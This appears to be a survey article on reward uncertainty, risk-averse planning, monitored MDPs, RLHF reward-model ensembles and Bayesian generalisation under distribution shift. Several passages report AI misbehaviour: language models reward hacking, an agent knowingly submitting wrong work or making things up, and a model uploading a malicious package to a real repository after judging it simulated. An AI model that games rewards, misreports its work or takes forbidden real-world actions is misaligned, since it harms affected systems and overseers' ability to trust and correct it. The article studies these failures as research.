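In the next task, there was no help action. Answering with digit a earned a + 1 if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if wrong. Answering "0" could gain 1 or lose about 0.22, while answering "9" could gain 10 or lose about 1.22. If all digits are equally common, a blind guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent names. Low digits are the cautious choice because their payoffs vary less, although nothing labels them as cautious. The more risk-averse agents named lower digits on average when they saw clothes. They did the same with letters, but the differences were smaller. Detecting unfamiliar pictures would not be enough here, because the task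 has no designated safe action to fall back on.

The researchers then added an action for requesting help, which gave a reward of 0.05 if a signal showed that help was available and −1.22 otherwise. On novel pictures, the risk-averse agents asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it was not, they never asked and named low digits instead. However, the most cautious agent became worse at its original task. Working on one picture at a time, it named 84% of new digits correctly when help was available and 89% when it was not. The corresponding agent that planned with the average reward got over 99% right in both cases.

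### Obstacles on the road

The last task required planning over several steps. A car drove at speeds from 0 to 3 along a two-lane road with a strip of rough ground on each side. It earned a reward of 1 for every cell it moved forward, lost 2 for every cell off the road, and lost twice its current speed when it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only off the road, but in the test they could also appear on it.

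Agents that planned with the average reward nearly always drove at full speed in the test. The more risk-averse agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute this to some reward models extending the collision penalty to obstacles on the road.

Suppose the car is about to hit an obstacle on the road. A fifth of the reward models predict a collision penalty of 6 at speed 3 and 2 at speed 1, and the others predict no penalty. The average predicted reward is 3 − 6/5 = 1.8 at speed 3 and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 at speed 1, so driving fast looks better. Under the pessimistic models, the car gets −3 at speed 3 and −1 at speed 1, so it should slow down. The car could be cautious because it had experienced collisions elsewhere. If training had contained no obstacles, the reward models might have had no reason to predict a penalty.

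### Rewards visible in only part of the world

An agent may also not see some of its rewards during training, for example because the person giving feedback is out of the room or a sensor fails. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduced a model for such cases in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. It adds a second decision process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward at each step. The agent should still maximise all the rewards, including those it cannot see.

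Such a problem is *solvable* if some policy is optimal under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe, and *unsolvable* otherwise. It is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal under at least one of these reward functions, for example because the agent never sees any reward.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) presents an algorithm for worlds small enough to list every state in a table. The algorithm approaches the best worst-case policy even if some rewards always stay hidden. In the paper's example, an agent has gone left many times but never observed the outcome. The outcome might be a snake, so the agent stops going left.

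An agent that uses a table learns about each state separately, so it can't apply what it learns about one state to another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses neural networks, which apply what they learn about rewards to similar states. In its experiment, a robot moved around a ten-by-ten room and watered eight plants. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. One network learned to predict rewards from the steps on which the robot saw them. A second network learned the value of each action from these predictions, including on steps where the robot did not see the reward.

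In one version, the robot could ask to be monitored, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. It soon learned to predict its rewards and stopped asking. A robot that treated every unseen reward as zero kept asking, because it counted watering a dry plant as a net reward of 0.8 with monitoring and zero without it.

### Plants and cacti

In the *half-room* task, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot cannot tell from those rewards whether plants on the right need water too. It still watered plants properly in both halves.

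Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured this with a ratio:

overgeneralisation = mean squared error of predicted rewards where rewards are hidden / mean squared error where they are visible

A ratio near 1 means the reward model is about as accurate in one half as in the other. In the half-room task, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013 over ten training runs.

In the next task, the right half also contained four cacti. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its input described them differently. The ratio rose to more than two billion.

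This number is a poor measure of how serious the error was. Suppose the average squared error is 0.2 in the right half and 0.0000000001 in the left, so the ratio is two billion. If more training makes the left half's error 100 times smaller, the ratio rises to 200 billion, although the robot treats cacti the same as before. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that the ratio kept growing during training. Their margin of error was ± 6.83 × 10¹³, over 30,000 times the estimate. A ratio near 1 can also mislead, because a model that was equally bad in both halves would score 1. The half-room result is convincing because the errors in both halves were close to zero. In the cactus task, the error for cacti stayed high throughout training, which is more informative than the ratio.

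The success and the failure came from the same extrapolation. In both tasks, the robot learned from the visible rewards to water dry plants and leave the floor alone, and its network extended this to anything that looked enough like a plant. The plants on the right needed water and the cacti did not, but no visible reward distinguished the two. A robot that assumed hidden rewards were zero left the cacti alone, but it also failed to water the plants on the right.

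The robot moved through both halves of the room during training, and its value network learned from both. Only the rewards on the right were missing. These experiments therefore test how an agent deals with unseen rewards in a familiar environment rather than an unfamiliar one. If cacti had first appeared after training, the value network would have had to extrapolate as well. The results also depend on when training stops, since the robot's performance in the half-room task began to decline after 5 to 7 million steps.

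### The botanical garden

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then combined hidden rewards with the k-of-N method. The left half of the room now contained plants and cacti, so the robot saw the rewards for watering both. The right half contained plants, cacti and four novel plants of types found nowhere else. Three binary digits described each type, with 110 for a plant, 011 for a cactus, 000 for the floor, and one of the five remaining combinations for a novel plant.

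They trained 500 reward models on the visible rewards. For each state, the method drew ten models, averaged the k lowest predictions, and repeated this 50 times with different models. The robot then learned its policy from these pessimistic rewards. The table shows how often it watered each type per episode, averaged over 30 random seeds:

| Type | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
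|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Plants, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel 010 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel 001 and 101 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a single reward model, the robot watered the novel type 100 about as often as real plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this type looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, 011.

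A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward for watering is a weighted sum of the three numbers. Plants then require w₁ + w₂ = 1, and cacti require w₂ + w₃ = −1. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 satisfy both equations and make type 100 worth 1, the same as a plant. Weights of 2, −1 and 0 also fit but make it worth 2, while weights of −1, 2 and −3 fit and make it worth −1. The visible rewards therefore don't determine the value of type 100. A training method biased toward small weights would produce 1, 0 and −1, which also make the other four novel types worth 0 or less. This matches what the robot did, although its network was not a weighted sum.

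The two risk-averse versions watered the super-plant about a fifth as often as the single-model robot did, and watered familiar plants 1.16 to 1.30 times as often. Most of the improvement came from averaging the models, not from caution. The 10-of-10 version, which only averages the models, reduced watering of the super-plant from 4.01 to 1.23. Going from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 reduced this further to 0.75, but also reduced watering of familiar plants by about 12%.

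The size of the reduction is uncertain too. The single-model robot's average of 4.01 waterings has a 95% interval of 0.81 to 8.02, which suggests that it watered the super-plant very often in a few runs and hardly at all in many. For example, three runs with 40 waterings each and 27 with none would average 4 and have a similarly wide interval. If the true average were 0.81, the 1-of-10 version's 0.75 would be almost no improvement, and if it were 8.02, the reduction would be more than tenfold. The averaged and risk-averse versions had much narrower intervals, so they at least behaved more consistently across runs.

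Mohammedalamen and Bowling treated less watering of novel plants as a success, but they did not measure the robot's performance on those plants against a true reward. If plant type 100 had needed water, the single-model robot would have looked after it best.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, used uncertainty in a simpler way, by dividing the estimated value of an action by a measure of doubt:

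score = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the average of five value estimates, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the ratings from three simulated human annotators. In the main experiments, λ was 2 and both α and β were 0.5, so an action with μ = 4, σₘ = 0.5 and σₕ = 1 scores 4/2.5 = 1.6. Unfortunately, uncertainty raises the score of an action with a negative value. With the same uncertainty, an action worth −4 scores −1.6, so the agent would prefer it to a certain loss of 2.

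The agent moved around a grid where the goal gave a reward of 10 and "trap" cells gave 4 but were bad under the true reward. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, a standard DQN agent visited traps about 4,290 times in 100 episodes. The agent with discounting visited them 274 times, 93.6% less often.

Singha counted these visits in the last 100 episodes of training, with the grid and traps unchanged. Similar results on smaller grids also came from the end of training on those grids. Even the disturbances that Singha calls "out-of-distribution" occurred during training. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method would help in an unseen environment.

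The simulated annotators also made the traps easier to detect, because one of them gave especially erratic ratings there. Real annotators might all agree on a wrong rating, in which case σₕ would be zero.

The agent also seems to have avoided its goal along with most of the traps. It earned an average of only 1.23 points per episode, which Singha attributes to its avoidance of traps. But 2.74 trap visits per episode add about 11 points, and the maximum of 80 steps subtracts 8, so the agent should have earned about 3 points even without reaching the goal.

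## Uncertainty in language-model reward models and agents

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Uncertainty matters here, as in the botanical garden, because the training data cover only some of what the reward model will have to score.

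### From comparisons to a reward

To collect the data, developers show people a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

P(y is preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

Brown and Young used this formula for an agent's choices between objects. If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

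Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. A reward model that scores two answers 5 and 4 makes the same prediction as one that scores them −3 and −4, yet an ensemble of the two would show high uncertainty about both answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls both models' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

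The language model then trains to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted. It is the average logarithm of how much more probable the model's answers have become. The best language model by this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose π₀ gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 attempts. The reward model wrongly scores it 8, and correctly scores all the other answers 0. With λ = 2, the optimal language model gives the bad answer 5% of the time. With λ = 1, it does so 75% of the time. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the gap between optimising the learned reward and optimising the true one grows exponentially with the reward model's error and with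 1/λ.

The people who made the comparisons may never have seen the bad answer. The reward model's training environment is the set of answers they compared, and its test environment is whatever the language model produces later. The language model therefore creates the test environment, and its training steers it towards answers with inflated scores. A low average error gives little protection against such answers, as with the terrain that made up one training sample in a thousand.

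Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that had looked equally good disagree under this shift. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. On new comparisons like those in training, the 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's replies. In the summary task, RLHF made the reward models agree even less about how to rank the language model's output, particularly when λ was small.

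### Ensembles, predicted distributions and Bayesian last layers

Most researchers estimate a reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble. Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers vary only a small part of one language model. They attach several small output networks, called heads, or train several sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the model's weights. Another option is to keep a single model and randomly switch off some of its units each time it scores an answer.

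Some reward models instead predict a distribution for each answer's reward, with a mean and a variance. A large variance moves the predicted preference towards 50%. According to *RewardUQ*, this variance captures randomness in the reward itself, not a lack of evidence. If some raters like short answers and others like long ones, the variance should stay high however many comparisons the model is trained on. For an answer unlike any in the training data, the predicted variance may be as wrong as the mean, because both are outputs of the same network.

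A Bayesian last layer derives the uncertainty from the training data. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, like the rewards for Alice's flights. The method starts from a normal prior over the weights and approximates the posterior by another normal distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the standard deviation of an answer's reward is

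u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + cI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ describe the preferred and the rejected answer, and c sets how narrow the prior is.

Suppose z contains two numbers and c is 1. In each of 99 comparisons, the answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, the same as before training. The method leaves the weight of an untested feature at its prior, as Bayes' rule did for the third terrain, but it can do this only for features that z represents. If the language model gives two different answers the same z, both get the same uncertainty.

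### Four categories of prediction

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: 20 heads on a frozen language model, eight sets of LoRA adapters, random switching with 20 patterns, and a Bayesian last layer. Each method puts an interval around every score. The reward model counts as confident about a comparison if the two intervals do not overlap, so each prediction falls into one of four categories:

| | Intervals do not overlap | Intervals overlap |
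|---|---|---|
| **Preferred answer scores higher** | Confident and right | Unconfident and right |
| **Preferred answer does not score higher** | Confident and wrong | Unconfident and wrong |

For example, the reward model is confident when the scores are 3 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 1, but not when they are 3 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 2.

To rank the methods, the paper combines the categories into one number:

ranking score = C⁺ / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − C⁻ / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

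A is the share of all predictions that are right, C⁺ the share that are confident and right, and C⁻ the share that are confident and wrong. A reward model with A = 80%, C⁺ = 40% and C⁻ = 5% scores 0.34. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and it would score 0.40. The score can therefore favour overconfidence, although the researchers limited the problem by applying calibration thresholds when they chose each method's settings.

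The reward models were trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection that covers chat, safety and reasoning. No method was consistently best, and the size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered most. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. Both of these methods leave the language model frozen, and both did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose language model, the two methods that adjust the model itself did better than these two. Increasing the model's size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

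Part of the benefit of specialised models comes from having more evidence, since they had already learned from about 26 million comparisons. Even so, a developer who wants better uncertainty estimates should probably choose the starting model before the uncertainty method.

The calibration error typically stayed below 0.1 on RewardBench, a dataset separate from those used in training. This is only a mild test of unfamiliar data, because nobody had optimised the answers in RewardBench against the reward models being tested. The researchers left that step out to study the uncertainty estimates alone, so their results don't show whether the intervals would widen around an answer like the one that wrongly scored 8.

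### Disagreement between identically trained models

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The ten gave clearly different scores even to a short factual answer about who created Superman. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the same researchers measured the disagreement on RewardBench, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the average variance across the ten models:

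| Part of RewardBench | Score of the preferred answer | Difference between the two answers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. Much of the disagreement in the first column is harmless because it comes from one model scoring everything higher than another. The second column removes these offsets, and the remaining disagreement is considerable for chat and close to zero for reasoning.

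The ten reward models were ten heads on one frozen language model, so they all used the same representation of an answer and could differ only in how they weighted it. The scores of ten fully separate models would probably differ more.

Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement to adjust the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With λ = 1, ordinary RLHF maximises the average of r − log(π/π₀), where π is the language model's probability for an answer. Their variance-aware version maximises the average of

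r − σ² log(π/π₀)

where σ² is the variance of the reward estimate for that answer. Suppose the bad answer that wrongly scores 8 has a variance of 4 and all other answers have a variance of 1. The optimal language model then gives the bad answer about 0.35% of the time instead of 75%. Where the reward models disagree, the language model stays close to its starting behaviour, much as the Lavaland robots did best with their training behaviour as the reference point.

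The experiments covered seven combinations of a language model and a source of rewards. For each, the researchers trained 80 language models in the ordinary way and 80 with the variance-aware method. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods, but its variance across runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the variance-aware method. In all seven combinations, the variance-aware method also lowered the risk of ending up no better than the starting model. This risk fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2, a small language model that trained with the ensemble of ten, and from 48% to 41% in the weakest case.

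The method thus made training more reliable but did not improve the typical result. Six of the seven combinations also had an artificial advantage. In these, a large language model gave each text a range of plausible scores. The researchers drew the training reward at random from this range and defined the true reward as its midpoint. This made the training reward correct on average, which a real reward model's output may not be.

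*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* describes a related method, which subtracts a weighted average from each reward and divides the result by the variance. Its authors proved that weighting the limit on drift by the reward's uncertainty minimises the risk of a worse model, for small changes and normally distributed errors that average zero. The practical method only approximates this. The table shows how often a language model with 7 billion parameters ended up no better than its starting point, depending on how far it was allowed to drift:

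| Method | KL divergence up to 0.5 | Up to 2 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Reward minus 0.1 × variance | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| Reward divided by variance | 7% | 6% | 5% |

Subtracting a multiple of the variance, a common form of caution, made almost no difference. Dividing by the variance helped less on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, reducing the risk at the loosest limit from 38% to 25%. This method also needs enough reward models to estimate the variance. In a simulation with only three, it was riskier than ignoring uncertainty.

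These tests used another reward model in place of the true reward, so they would not have revealed an error that it shared with the ensemble. Each run also optimised a single ensemble member's score, so the results don't show how much averaging the members' scores would have helped alone, and in the botanical garden averaging produced most of the improvement.

### Errors that every member shares

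Disagreement is a useful warning only if the reward models make different errors. Suppose every member of an ensemble overrates a certain kind of answer by 2 points and also makes an individual error with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error of a single model is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. Averaging five models reduces it to 2.4, but adding more models cannot bring it below 2. The spread of the scores reflects only the individual errors, so it does not reveal the shared one.

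Variance-aware training can amplify an error that the reward models share. If they all score the bad answer close to 8, with a variance of only 0.5, the penalty for drifting towards that answer becomes weaker. The optimal language model then gives the bad answer 99% of the time, compared with 75% under ordinary RLHF.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble share errors in practice. They compared ensembles of five reward models built from separately pretrained language models with ensembles of five built from the same pretrained model. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. The researchers combined the scores in several ways, including the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the lowest score, the worst-case rule, worked less well than these.

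No ensemble eliminated *reward hacking*, in which a language model scores highly by exploiting the reward model's errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, all the reward models gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not address the request.

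We cannot expect a different random seed to fix errors of this kind. If raters tend to prefer longer summaries in the comparison data, every reward model trained on it can learn to favour length, just as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right across repeated training runs.

The theory has since caught up with this finding. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, optimising the mean of enough models does as well as optimising the true reward. If the models share errors, reward hacking persists. The same paper has a formula for how much the true reward r* changes when a language model optimises a learned reward r:

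change in r* = Cov(r*, exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)])

The covariance and the average E are both taken over the starting model's answers, so developers can estimate the change before training if they can score a sample of those answers by the true reward. If the bad answer in the example with λ = 1 has a true reward of −2 and the others have 0, the formula gives a loss of about 1.5. However, a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing the bad one, in which case the estimated loss would be zero.

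Much of the practical work since 2023 has reduced the compute that ensembles need instead of making their members more varied. The four methods in *RewardUQ* all estimate uncertainty from a single pretrained language model, and so do the ensembles of Banerjee and colleagues. Every member therefore lacks whatever that language model fails to represent. Pretraining the members separately would make them more varied, but it would take far more compute, and they would still learn from the same human comparisons.

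### Agents that should ask their user

A language-model agent can sometimes ask its user what they want instead of guessing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current agents ask when they should. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each task. For example, a query might have to count "quick pit stops" when nothing defines "quick", or a request might contain two conflicting requirements.

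The annotators checked that an agent could neither look up the missing information nor easily guess it. The agent can ask a simulated human, a second language model that supplies a missing piece only if the question targets it, so asking at random moments, which helped in CoinRun, would not be enough. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent has started working. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description.

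The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps the agent resolves. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores 14.5%, because only 8% of its questions are relevant.

With all the information supplied, the four models in the main experiment solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5% to 39% and 1% to 9%. Trinh and colleagues also published results for newer models. The table shows seven of the ten models on their full list, with the last three columns combining both kinds of task:

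| Model | Software tasks solved | Database tasks solved | Questions that were relevant | Gaps resolved | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 27% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 39% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 39% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 35% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 0% | 29% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
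| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2% | 5% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what the best agents can now do.

The low success rates follow almost directly from the share of gaps resolved, because an agent fails a task if it leaves even one gap unresolved. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks, which have four gaps on average. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts would succeed in 36% of tasks, close to the measured 39%.

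The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 usually didn't notice that something was missing, so they carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but still didn't act on it. The researchers classified 20 of its failures on database tasks as cases where it pursued the wrong aim, made something up or knowingly submitted bad work. In eight of these, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked.

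Trinh and colleagues then tested whether training could improve these skills. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks from one domain, repeated the experiment with the other, and tested on 30 held-out tasks per domain. The agent received 0.3 for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier question. At the end, it also received the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that uncovers a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Asking raises the expected reward if the chance of uncovering a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. As with the choice of λ in risk-averse planning, the designer has to set the penalty for a needless question.

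After training, the model asked more relevant questions, resolved more gaps and succeeded more often on held-out tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than within the same domain. The size of the gains is uncertain because each of the 30 test tasks accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the success rate.

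Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve by itself, a skill that does not depend on the domain. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation. A model could improve just by learning that something is always missing, because every task in both domains had at least three gaps and the same tool for asking. Mixing in complete tasks, where the model should ask no questions, would help separate the two explanations.

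### Doubt about the setting

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later showed separate copies of this model the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly recognised signs of a real system in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mentioned this possibility more often but acted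 much as before. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when the output plainly stated that the host was on the public internet. These incidents concern uncertainty about the setting rather than the reward. At one point, the model reasoned that uploading the package to the real repository would be unacceptable, but then concluded that the repository was probably simulated.

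## Whether a more accurate belief also generalises better

Researchers usually try to improve an agent's belief by making it more accurate, for example by computing the posterior more exactly or by adjusting a model's confidence to match how often it is right. They generally hope the agent will then also do better in new environments, but there are two views on whether it will.

On the first view, a correct belief is enough for an agent to generalise well. A posterior that gives the third terrain's weight equal chances of being +1, 0 and −1 reflects that training left the weight undetermined, and a suitable planner can take this into account. The theorem by Ghosh and colleagues supports this view when the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. When an agent with a supposedly Bayesian belief fails, the cause is probably the approximation, such as five networks used in place of a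 full posterior.

On the second view, correctness and generalisability can conflict. A belief may fit the training evidence better and still work less well in a new environment, because its untested parts come from a prior that nobody chose with that environment in mind. An accurate belief may also leave the agent so uncertain that it does nothing useful.

### Faithful inference on corrupted pictures

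The most direct test, led by Pavel Izmailov, comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. A Bayesian neural network holds a posterior over its own weights and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, approximates this posterior much more accurately than an ensemble does, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. In an earlier study Izmailov led, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), HMC needed as much computation on one set of small photographs as 60 million rounds of ordinary training.

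The HMC average was more accurate than every alternative on new photographs of the same kind, including an ensemble of 50 networks. But it was the worst method tested on corrupted versions of the photographs, and when the corruption was strong, even a single conventionally trained network did better.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigates why Bayesian averages can do worse than conventional networks on corrupted images. On clean pictures, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single conventional network. On the most heavily pixelated pictures, it was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. On handwritten digits with added fog, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. The Bayesian networks coped well with digits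 that were only rotated, shifted or stretched.

The cruder approximations did better under the shift, which contradicts the simplest form of the first view. However, the faithful posterior was slightly better than an ensemble at recognising pictures from a different collection as unfamiliar, so an agent that could ask for help might still have benefited from it.

### Weights that training never constrained

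Izmailov and colleagues traced the failure to parts of the picture that never vary in training. In the digit pictures, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The network always multiplies their weights by zero, so these weights keep their prior distribution, like the weight of the third terrain.

Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A hundred pixels were always black in training, and their weights have a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a corruption gives each of these pixels a value of 1, they add a random number with a standard deviation of 10 to the sum. Leaving aside the other pixels, the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 4, a change that the rest of the network was never trained to handle.

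Conventional training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which happens to avoid the problem. The penalty pushes any weight that doesn't improve the fit to the training data towards zero, so the corner pixels don't affect the network's output, whatever their value. An ensemble averages such networks, so it is robust for the same reason.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that the problem with black pixels also arises whenever the training inputs all satisfy the same linear equation, for example if two pixels always have equal values. They confirmed this by adding noise to the digits. Noise in the 50 directions in which the training pictures varied least harmed the Bayesian average but not the conventional network, while noise in the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

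If the prediction is a weighted sum, as in Bayesian linear regression, the average over the posterior equals the conventional prediction and the problem does not arise. Most of the explicit beliefs in the gridworld and flight experiments were over rewards that are weighted sums. An agent that planned with the mean of such a belief would ignore the third terrain, just as a conventional network ignores the corner pixels.

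### Two opposite changes to the prior

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that depends on how much the training inputs vary:

variance of the weights in a direction = α × variance of the inputs in that direction + ε

Here α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the weight of a pixel that was always black has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the hundred corrupted pixels change the sum by about 0.1 instead of 10. With this prior, the Bayesian networks did much better on most corruptions and about as well as ensembles overall. They still did worse than a single conventional network on pictures with altered contrast, and one type of network needed a further change to its prior.

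This prior assumes that a feature which never varied in training doesn't matter. That is nearly always true of specks in the corner of a digit image, but it is dangerous to assume about rewards. An agent that used the same prior for the third terrain would be almost certain that its weight was close to 0, so even a worst-case planner would take route A across the unknown cell.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, changed the prior in the opposite direction. In a standard Bayesian model, the posterior over the weights doesn't depend on the new input. They let the prior also depend on the new input, so that an unfamiliar input increases uncertainty about the weights. To prepare the model for such inputs, they trained it on many small random samples of the training data, which differ from one another by chance. The method improved both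 accuracy and uncertainty estimates under shift, but when the training boards have only grass and dirt, samples of them can't include the third terrain.

Slavutsky and Blei also explain why distance from the training data only imperfectly predicts how well a classifier will do. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes will usually do well far from it, but one trained only on extreme cases will do badly near the boundary, even though those inputs lie between the ones it trained on.

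A defender of the first view can reply that the original prior was unreasonable, since nobody believes that corner pixels have large random effects on which digit a picture shows. With a sensible prior, a faithful posterior might have generalised well. This reply is fair, but it makes the first view much less useful. The two remedies make opposite assumptions about untested features, and the training data cannot show which is right.

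### Calibration on familiar and shifted data

Few researchers have enough compute to run HMC, so most studies compare less demanding methods by their calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* covers 420 networks and eight tasks, with realistic shifts such as a change of medical scanner. Single networks were best calibrated under shift when the correction to their confidence also used a few unrelated pictures of textures, but this often made calibration worse on familiar data. Using ensembles or starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration on both shifted and familiar data, so this trade-off can be avoided.

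*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, standard corrections sometimes left image classifiers worse calibrated than no correction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a Bayesian classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The study also ranked 16 models by calibration, and the rankings on clean and cloudy images were almost unrelated. When two models were compared, the one better calibrated on clean images was also better calibrated under moderate cloud only about 54% of the time. Letting the models abstain when they were unsure did not solve the problem, because they were confident about many of their mistakes.

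Results for language models are similarly mixed. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a correction applied after training gave the best calibration on familiar questions and under small shifts, but a method that was Bayesian throughout training did better under three of four large shifts. In *CALIBER* (2026), however, a method trained on mathematics also improved calibration on two sets of general questions.

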